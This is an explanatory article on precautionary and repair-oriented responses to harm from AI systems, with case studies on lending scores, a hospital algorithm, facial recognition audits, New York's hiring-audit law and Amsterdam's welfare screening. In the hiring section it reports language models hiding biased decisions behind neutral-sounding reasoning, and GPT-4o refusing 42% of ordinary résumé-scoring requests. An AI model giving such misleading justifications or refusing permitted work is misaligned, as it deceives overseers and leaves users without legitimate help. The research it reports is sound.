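# Precautionary and action-oriented approaches to harms from AI systems

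## Repairing a harmful system or holding it back

Precautionary and action-oriented approaches are two ways to deal with harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do to people. Under the action-oriented approach, developers, users or regulators look early for bias or other harm in a system that is or will be in use, and correct it. Under the precautionary approach, they ask whether and when the system should go into use, and restrict it while serious harm is possible but unproven. The systems range from programs that rank benefit claimants or patients to large language models, which can write text and code and carry out tasks for almost anyone.

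The two approaches are tendencies that nobody founded as a pair. The people who lean toward one or the other have no fixed name, and many of them do both. The approaches differ in the first question people ask about a troubling system, which is either how to fix it or whether and when it should be used.

### A system that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank wants a program to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. It collects records of 10,000 past loans, including each borrower's income, debts and address and how the loan ended. A learning algorithm searches these records, called the training data, for patterns that connect what the bank knew at the start with the outcome. The finished system then scores each new applicant from 0 to 100, with higher scores for those more likely to default. According to *Classification*, a textbook chapter on this kind of prediction, the method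 depends on such patterns and is specific to a population. A system trained on salaried workers in one city may make very inaccurate predictions about farmers.

To turn a risk score into a yes-or-no decision, a bank picks a threshold, say 60, and refuses everyone above it. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt call this a threshold classifier in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. A false positive is an applicant whom the system flags as a bad risk but who would have repaid, and a false negative is one whom it lets through and who then defaults. (The Philadelphia Fed counts a granted loan as the positive, so its labels are reversed.) Lowering the threshold catches more future defaulters but turns away more good customers, and raising it does the reverse.

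The proportion of refusals that are mistakes depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of a group that has the property the system tries to detect. If 100 of 1,000 loan applicants would default, the base rate is 10%. A system that flags 70% of future defaulters and 10% of everyone else would then flag 70 people correctly and 90 wrongly. If the base rate falls to 2% while the program and those percentages stay the same, the system flags 14 of the 20 future defaulters and 98 of the 980 people who would have repaid, so seven in eight refusals are mistakes.

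The bank also sees only one of its two kinds of error. False negatives appear in its accounts as unpaid loans, but false positives leave no record, because people who were refused a loan never had the chance to repay it.

Errors can also affect some people more than others. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the biases of human thinking from bias in data, which is systematic error. Suppose the bank's officers gave applicants from one district shorter repayment terms for years, which caused more of them to miss payments. The training data include the missed payments but not the repayment terms. A system built on those data will give people from that district high risk scores, no matter which officer handles the application. Machine learning can automate a historical bias in this way, as seems to have happened with a recruitment system that discriminated against women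 and that Amazon dropped in early 2017.

All of this stays inside the bank until deployment, when the bank starts using the system in ways that affect people. The system is deployed once officers refuse a shopkeeper a loan because of its score, but not during a trial run in which they ignore the scores. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) define harm from algorithms as the bad experiences that follow from deployment and operation. They identify five kinds of harm, drawn from 172 papers and frameworks. The refused loan is an allocative harm, which concerns who gets what. The other four are demeaning representations of groups, worse service for some users, harm between people, such as harassment, and damage to society at large.

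### Two first questions

Suppose a residents' association now complains that the bank turns away too many people from the district. An action-oriented bank orders an audit, a structured test of the system's performance and errors, often broken down by group. The auditors might find that the system flags 20% of the reliable payers in the district and 8% of those elsewhere. (This comparison requires repayment records for some people with high scores, which the bank may have to create by lending to a few of them.) Engineers then look for the cause, add the missing loan terms to the data or move the threshold, and test again. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) call this repair and describe it as a dominant approach in both research and policy proposals.

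A precautionary bank first asks whether it needs automatic scoring at all, and whether it could wait a year or score only small loans. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, call the most drastic answers non-development, which is an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, and abandonment, which is a decision to stop building or using one. They treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself, since it can spare people a system that does not work or deprive them of one that would have helped. Organisations also abandon systems because money runs out or customers lose interest, so the number of abandoned systems is a poor measure of precaution.

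Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems that critics wanted gone and found that owners had abandoned 24, mostly after deployment. They chose the cases because of the campaigns, so 24 in 40 is not an estimate of how often owners give in to critics. Timing is another reason to read such counts with care, because withdrawing a system after it has hurt people is too late to prevent that harm, as a precautionary approach aims to do.

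Other writers make much the same distinction. *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, an essay on the LPE Project's law and political economy blog, describes a first wave of research that improves existing systems and a second wave that asks whether anyone should use them. *Against AI Half Measures*, an essay on AI regulation, argues more bluntly that "even unbiased systems are a threat to the vulnerable."

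Lending is a good test of that claim. The bank could repair its score until the error rates matched in every district, and the loans could still ruin people. The LPE Project essay quotes research on mobile lending in Kenya, where small loans sometimes cost as much as 100 percent a year. An unbiased score would spread a harmful product evenly. The fault then seems to lie in the interest rate, which a regulator could cap without changing the score, but an audit of error rates would never have revealed the problem.

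### What anyone knows about the harm

The strength of the case for holding a system back depends partly on what is known. Analysis usually starts from the distinction between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* traces this distinction to Frank Knight's 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. The bank faces risk when it asks how many borrowers like its past ones will default. It faces uncertainty when it asks what would happen to a town if every lender bought the same system and refused the same families, because there are no records from which to estimate this.

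The boundary between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than the definitions suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), only textbook cases such as fair dice and coins have fully known probabilities, and treating a real decision as one of risk simplifies it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises Dominic Roser's argument that policymakers nearly always have some estimate and should use the best one available, even if it is poor, which would make the distinction irrelevant in practice. Roser nevertheless favours precaution. Even if an estimate is always available, a failure rate from long experience with a machine part should be treated differently from an expert's guess about a new part. The guess is far more likely to change, so a plan that relies on it should be easy to revise.

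Lawyers similarly distinguish prevention from precaution. In *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, de Sadeleer writes that prevention deals with risks that are certain, while precaution requires only that a risk be suspected or feared. If the audit has shown that the bank wrongly refuses people from the district at more than twice the usual rate, stopping those refusals is prevention. Holding the system back because of the complaints, before anyone has measured anything, is precaution. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, adds a further state, ignorance, in which even the possible effects are unknown.

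Rippe and Willemsen (2018), in *The Idea of Precaution*, observe that German speakers often treat "prevention" and "precaution" as synonyms, while specialists writing in French and Italian distinguish them. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* follows the economists Gollier and Treich, for whom prevention manages risk and precaution manages the wait for better information. The same chapter notes that a sharp line is hard to draw because science always leaves some doubt. It also excludes imaginary dangers, so a precautionary measure needs some scientific basis for suspecting harm.

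It also matters whether the harm can be undone. The bank can find the people it wrongly refused, offer them loans and pay compensation, but it cannot reopen a shop that closed three years ago for lack of credit. De Sadeleer's case for acting early is strongest for irreversible damage like this, and for damage that is too diffuse for the courts to handle or too expensive to repair. Deployment can also be hard to reverse, even when the individual harms are not. For example, a bank that has dismissed its loan officers cannot quickly go back to having people assess applications.

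### Where the approaches meet and where they part

Repair and precaution overlap because both can involve acting early, as when auditors test a system before launch or regulators postpone the launch. Shelby and colleagues, who aim to help developers reduce harm, want developers to anticipate it early in a product's development.

Precaution also does not have to mean a ban. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) describes it as a strategy for dealing with uncertainty that does not necessarily keep a product off the market. The precautionary principle is a rule on acting against possible serious harm before science is certain, and it has weak and strong versions. Bourguignon reports that, according to many authors, even its strictest reading requires no particular measure. The OECD counts monitoring as a precaution, along with steps that make a harm easier to control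 if it occurs. So if the bank suspects but cannot yet prove that its score is unfair to the district, having an officer reread every refusal there is a precautionary repair.

Restricting a system can also allow time to repair it. According to Bourguignon, one of the European Commission's conditions for precautionary measures is that they stay open to review as new data come in. A bank that has switched off its system, for example, can switch it on again once the audit finds no problems. The LPE Project essay calls the two waves "largely complementary" because people who slow deployment give reformers time to work. It also predicts disagreements. Someone who wants facial recognition to work equally well for minorities may want more minority faces in the databases, while someone who finds the technology oppressive will oppose adding them.

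Before car airbags came into mass use around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies representing people of many body weights, including infants and pregnant women. Inflating airbags still injured a considerable number of people, and engineers then cut the injuries substantially by studying real accidents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts. More time in the laboratory might never have revealed the problem. Learning from real accidents was tolerable largely because most of the injuries were minor. For harm on a scale that could damage humanity, the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) rejects waiting to see the harm before deciding how to mitigate it.

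The two approaches differ on what to do while the evidence is missing. An action-oriented bank keeps scoring loan applicants with the system while the auditors work. A precautionary one keeps the system off, or confines it to small loans, until they finish. Either approach can be wrong, by needlessly restricting a harmless system or by permitting a harmful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Hardly anyone objects to delaying the flight, because a delay is only a nuisance if the engine is sound, while flying with a bad engine may be a disaster. Scientists, by contrast, guard mainly against announcing effects that do not exist. That rule is sensible for deciding what goes into textbooks, but a regulator who adopts it will allow some harm while the proof accumulates.

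The burden of proof determines who must show that a system is safe or harmful before a decision is made. If the default is to let the bank use its scoring program, the residents have to prove the harm, and they have neither the data nor the program. Rippe and Willemsen would put the burden on those whose actions raise the fear, who would have to show that serious damage is extremely improbable. They argue this for environmental biotechnology and leave open whether it applies to other fields. Bourguignon finds that more authors see a reversed burden as one possible result of precaution than as its essence. For AI, Maciej Kuziemski proposes in the Gulf Times to shift responsibility to the creators of algorithms, arguing that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that a system is harmless. That is true when nobody has looked for harm, but a thorough audit that finds none is some evidence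 of safety. The bank's accounts never show wrongful refusals, so a lack of known harm before the audit is very weak evidence that its program is safe.

The remaining difference is whether not using the system is an option. Repair, as Johnson and colleagues define it, improves a system that keeps running, while abandonment ends that kind of automation. Safety engineers face a similar choice when they can either put extinguishers next to a flammable material or replace it. They have a reason to prefer replacement, because as long as the material is there, an unforeseen chain of events can ignite it. This comparison makes non-use look slightly better than it is, since someone still has to decide about the loans, and the bias came from the old loan officers, who gave one district short terms.

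Neither approach is best in every case, and the choice between them depends on four questions. Can the harm be measured, including harm to people who drop out of the records? If it can, would a repair remove it, or is the system's purpose the problem? How serious are the consequences of needless restriction and of missed harm, and who bears them? Can deployment be undone if the system turns out badly?

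## How bias is found and corrected

An action-oriented bank that takes the residents' complaint seriously works through a cycle. It chooses which groups and which type of error to compare, tests the system, looks for the cause of any gap, corrects it, tests again, and monitors the system in use. Much of the result depends on choices the bank makes before testing.

If the bank only compares the district with the rest of the city, it will learn nothing about women, or about women in the district, and it will miss problems in any other group it does not compare. But as the bank adds more groups, they get smaller. If the records contain only 12 reliable payers over 80, a single extra refusal raises that group's error rate by about eight percentage points.

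The bank also has to choose a measure of error. It could compare how often it refuses people from each group, or how often it refuses people in each group who would have repaid (the false positive rate). It could also check calibration, meaning whether people with the same score default equally often regardless of group. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, and it usually cannot pass them all when the groups default at different rates. The sensible choice is the measure closest to the harm. The residents say that the bank turns away people who would repay, so the false positive rate fits their complaint.

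A gap in error rates can have several causes. The system might flag 20% of the district's reliable payers and 8% of those elsewhere because it had too few records from the district, because the records were misleading, or because many reliable payers there score just above the threshold. These causes need different repairs. Engineers then need to test the repair on records they did not use to make it. A correction can also shift the bias to other people, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, its trial system for screening welfare applications. The system also needs monitoring because conditions change. A system that passes its test in March may fail by November if a large employer closes and the default rate jumps.

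### Data, objective and threshold

Engineers can correct a system in its training data, in its training objective, or in the threshold that turns scores into decisions.

The best repair to the data is usually to supply what is missing, such as the shorter repayment terms that the bank's officers gave people in the district. If the bank has lost that information, it can reweight the records it still has. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, 600 from the rest of the city (group A) and 400 from the district (group B). The label is whether the borrower missed payments, and a borrower who did counts as a positive. Group A has 180 positives, or 30%, and group B has 200, or 50%. Each record then gets this weight:

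weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of all records that a combination would have if missed payments were equally common in both groups, and the denominator is its actual share. Since 380 of the 1,000 borrowers missed payments, the weight for group A's positives is 0.60 × 0.38 / 0.18, or about 1.27.

| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
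| A, missed payments | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
| A, paid on time | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |
| B, missed payments | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |
| B, paid on time | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies its error on each record by that record's weight, so a missed payment in the district counts as about three quarters of a record. Both groups now have 38% positives (228 of 600 and 152 of 400), and the bank has not deleted or changed any records.

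Reweighting is reasonable here because the bank's own loan terms caused the difference between the groups. If people in the district were more likely to miss payments even on identical loans, the weighted data would understate their risk, and the bank would lend to more people who could not repay. Reweighting also does not guarantee equal error rates. It breaks the link between group and label, but the groups still differ in income, debt and address, so the system may still flag more people in one of them. The bank must also know each borrower's group, which is awkward for traits such as ethnicity. The EU has special rules on using such data to correct bias.

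A learning algorithm minimises a training objective, normally the average error of its predictions. Engineers can add a penalty for a gap between groups, making the objective error + λ × gap, where λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one version of the bank's system misjudges 10% of applicants and has a gap of 12 points between the groups' false positive rates, while a second version misjudges 11% and has a gap of 3 points. With λ at zero, the algorithm selects the first version because it is more accurate. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.16 and 0.125, so it selects the second. Someone at the bank has to choose λ, because the mathematics does not determine how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

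Moving the threshold does not change the scores. Suppose 1,000 people from the district apply, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. With a threshold of 60, the bank refuses 160 of the reliable payers and 140 of the future defaulters. If it raises the threshold to 70 for the district, it might refuse only 64 reliable payers and 90 future defaulters. The false positive rate would fall from 20% to 8%, and 96 more good customers would get loans, but so would 50 more people who will default. Two applicants with a score of 65 would also get different decisions because of where they live. Changing the threshold requires no retraining, so even a bank that bought its score from a vendor can do it.

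### When the target is wrong

None of these repairs would have been the obvious way to fix a program that US hospitals used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that the program was predicting the wrong thing. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for this help automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th.

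The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the automatic threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure at the same scores. The program did not use race as an input, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical spending as a proxy for illness. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, perhaps because of poorer access to care, mistrust of the health system or doctors' bias. The program therefore ranked Black patients as healthier than they were, even when it predicted spending well.

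Whether an audit could find the bias depended on which error the auditor chose to measure at the start. An auditor who compared the scores with spending would have passed the program, because among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared scores with illness, which required diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims that outsiders seldom get.

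To estimate the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair ranking. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who automatically qualified, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation doesn't forecast what a repaired program would do, because it used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real program would have to predict.

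The researchers also trained three new programs in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total spending, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable spending (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The highest-risk patients chosen by predicted illness accounted for somewhat less of all spending than those chosen by predicted spending (12.1% against 16.5%), but they had more of the illness.

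Doctors closed little of the gap themselves. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, hardly more than the 18.3% expected from enrolling patients with similar scores at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. If this result carries over from medicine to lending, a bank officer who rereads refusals with the score in front of them will probably not correct much of the bias.

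The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted spending, and the excess fell to 7,758. That is a reduction of 84% by the paper's own counts, though Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives 86%. This is strong evidence that a new target can remove most of this kind of bias. However, the result comes from recalculated scores. The manufacturer had not yet built the change into its product, so the study did not measure whether more sick patients received help.

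### Language models that judge job applicants

A company that rents a large language model has fewer of these repairs available. It cannot retrain the model or choose a new target, and often it can change only the text it sends. Many employers who use such models to assess job applicants therefore add an instruction to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this instruction often fails in tests that resemble real hiring, although early tests had suggested that it works.

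In one study, researchers gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, together with one of four anti-bias instructions. The models showed little bias in a simple version of the test. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models justified the biased decisions on neutral grounds in their written reasoning, so a manager who read it would not have noticed the bias.

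The correction that did work changed the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. A trait such as gender often corresponds to a particular direction in these activations. Karvonen and Marks found this direction by taking the difference between the average activations for texts about men and for texts about women. They then set every résumé to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If men averaged 4 and women 10, every résumé would get a 7, and the rest of the activations would stay the same. Bias usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by between 1% and 3.7% for models from the Gemma-3 family.

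The researchers derived the directions from artificial examples, and the correction still worked on real résumés, which makes it less likely that they had tuned it to the test. The correction also helped when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college. But it requires access to the model's internals, so developers and anyone running an openly released model can use it, while a company that rents a closed model cannot.

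A company that uses a language model to score résumés can reduce gender bias by removing applicants' names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato, and the models scored it from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average than identical ones with male names, a small difference that could still matter for applicants close to a threshold. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference overall, although the gap shrank somewhat in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and grew in Llama 3.3. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap.

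The success of removing names is limited evidence that it would work in practice, because the names were the only difference between the résumés, and without them the models were scoring identical documents. Real applications contain other clues, such as colleges and hobbies, and the Japanese format normally includes a photograph. When a filter replaced the names with a placeholder, GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the time, apparently because of its own safety filter. An employer who did not test again might have removed a small bias but left many applicants without a score.

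Both studies found a bias against men, whereas much of the older research on hiring found a bias against women. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention one possible explanation, which is that developers overcorrected for prejudice in the training data. If so, an earlier correction caused the bias that these researchers were trying to correct. Companies have since released newer models, so the sizes of the effects may be out of date. But an instruction failed after passing simpler tests, which is a reason for caution even if those sizes have changed.

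### Pressure from public tests

A correction helps only once the system's owner applies it. The health program's manufacturer cooperated willingly, but other companies may need pressure. The best-known attempt to apply it is Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the programs again a year later to see whether the companies had improved them.

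The original test used photographs of members of parliament, chosen so that 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. Common collections of faces at the time had far fewer of both, so a program could do well on them while failing on darker-skinned women. Without access to the programs' workings, the researchers submitted photographs as any customer could and compared error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

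"Gender Shades" followed a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the company before the public. On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent the paper, with the companies' names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Press coverage naming the companies followed on February 9, 2018. The researchers named several competitors at once so that a company that did nothing would look worse when its rivals improved. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

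On August 21, 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups for which each program was most and least accurate.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Amazon | no test | 31.37 |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5 |

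Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They did not rise for lighter-skinned men, and overall error fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points. In this case the companies did not have to give up accuracy to reduce the gap, probably because the programs had so much room to improve on the faces they handled worst.

It is harder to show that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so comparing them with the other companies cannot show whether they improved more slowly or started further behind. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They picked Kairos partly because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades, so the audit had put some pressure on it too. A stronger design would test all five companies at the start, publicly name some of them at random and then retest all five.

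The companies' statements are better evidence that the audit led to the changes, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. The audit probably at least made the work a higher priority, though perhaps the companies would have done it eventually. Buolamwini took part in both tests, but counting wrong answers on a fixed set of photographs leaves little room for a researcher's preferences to affect the result.

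It is also uncertain what the companies improved. They did not have the set of photographs, but the original paper explained how to rebuild it, so they could have tuned their programs to similar faces. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. These tests measured how well programs guess someone's gender, but police often want to match two photographs of the same person. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Even correcting these errors completely would not settle whether the police should have the technology, and some US cities have banned its use.

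### A law that requires audits

Gender Shades depended on researchers with the time and skill to run it, but New York City has tried to make audits routine. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Auditors calculate each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a longstanding rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

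The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws. The theory was that publicity would reduce bias, because applicants would avoid unfair tools and employers would buy better ones.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may have an unfavourable audit that it prefers not to publish.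 Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. That is suspiciously few, because auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the rule. The auditors also said that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes nothing risks a penalty of at most $1,500 per violation per day and may never face a complaint, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case.

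For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 of them in 44 reports, and found that 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This result is worse than the earlier, smaller count, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low. The result also shows that publication alone did not stop employers from using tools with low ratios.

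Many of the ratios are also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the auditors left those people out of the calculation. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 27% (40 out of 150) if none of them advanced and 60% (90 out of 150) if all of them did. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues found that, across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on such extreme assumptions. If the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%, which is a fairer guide.

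Other audits did not usefully test how the employer's tool treats people, though such audits can still satisfy the law. The law lets employers pool their data, so an audit may include few or none of an employer's own applicants. When there was not enough real data, some auditors used invented data, and in one case they generated the applicants' scores at random.

City officials did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the responsible city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible ones. The staff also called the city's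 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, in some cases, demonstrations of the tools.

None of this research documents a hiring tool being repaired because of the law. That may be partly because repairs are hard to detect. Gerchick and colleagues had 25 reports from the first year, but found audits from both 2023 and 2024 for only 13 of them. The documents rarely identified the tool's version, so a better impact ratio could have come from a better tool or from different applicants. They recommend a public archive of audits with version numbers, which would at least allow before-and-after comparisons. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio and simplifying the law's definition to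 cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants.

Lawmakers wrote the law to expose bias in systems already in use, but it may have had more effect on whether employers use such tools than on how well the tools work. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The accounting firm PwC had a new tool audited before putting it into use, according to PwC's *Independent Bias Audit* (2026), while reserving the right to argue that the law does not cover it. The auditors finished on May 21, 2026, and PwC planned to distribute the tool no earlier than June 17.

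## When correction does not work

Amsterdam voluntarily did much of what New York's law tries to get employers to do. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a system to screen welfare applications. City staff tested it for bias, corrected the bias they found, disclosed how the system worked and, in 2023, tried it on real applicants. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the system.

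Outsiders can follow this repair closely because officials gave journalists code, documents and results on request. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes eight months of tests by an investigative newsroom. Data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the newsroom's tests and returned totals for each group. The tests did not exactly reproduce all of the city's earlier figures, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

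### A system meant to reduce investigations

Every application for welfare in Amsterdam goes to a caseworker, who looks for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and the applicants may have to wait longer for their money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find a problem. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

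Officials also had in mind a scandal involving child care benefits. Over six years, the national government, using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The team trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". They used an explainable boosting machine, a model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that people can see what raised a score. The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Smart Check flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

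According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flag deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third decided on the application for the benefit. So the main harm from a wrong flag was a needless investigation, with the delay and distress it brings. Weerts (2026) notes in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that selecting someone for a check counts as a disadvantage in Dutch discrimination law even if no penalty follows.

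With that harm in mind, the city chose to equalise the false positive share. This is the number of people in a group whom the system wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group who applies. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply and the system wrongly flags 120 of the women and 100 of the men, the shares are 12% and 10%. (The false positive rate divides by a smaller number, the applicants whose applications do not need investigating.)

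To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model had no information on nationality or gender, so the bias must have come through other features.

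The team also measured the caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. That bias was in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data by nationality, as the bank could do for its missed payments. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the model had already been biased against full-time parents and that reweighting increased this bias. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

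Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials that reweighting could leave biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

The pilot most likely ran from April to August 2023. Those dates appear on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, and in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a law journal article that cites the city's final evaluation. Lighthouse dates the pilot from June to August, and the Algorithm Register from April to July. The register's text describes the pilot as still under way, so July was probably the planned end date.

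Before the correction, Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag men and people who were not Dutch nationals. The corrected system scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other people. Lighthouse also found that investigations increased, although the city had built the system to reduce them.

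People who worked on Smart Check wanted more time to refine it, perhaps another 12 months. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed to his decision the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The alderman later spoke of "enormous bias", whereas openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. The milder description may be more accurate, because the numbers were small. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of women and men applied, a gap of 22% would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the system treated women and men alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The pilot is therefore fairly weak evidence that the system had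 become biased against women, and better evidence that the city could not show that its correction had worked.

It is also unclear whether Smart Check found problems better than caseworkers did. Lighthouse found hardly any change in the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation. Çapkurt, citing the city, reports that the system selected applications more effectively, and openresearch.amsterdam has false positives falling. (Çapkurt is vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, which had approved the project.)

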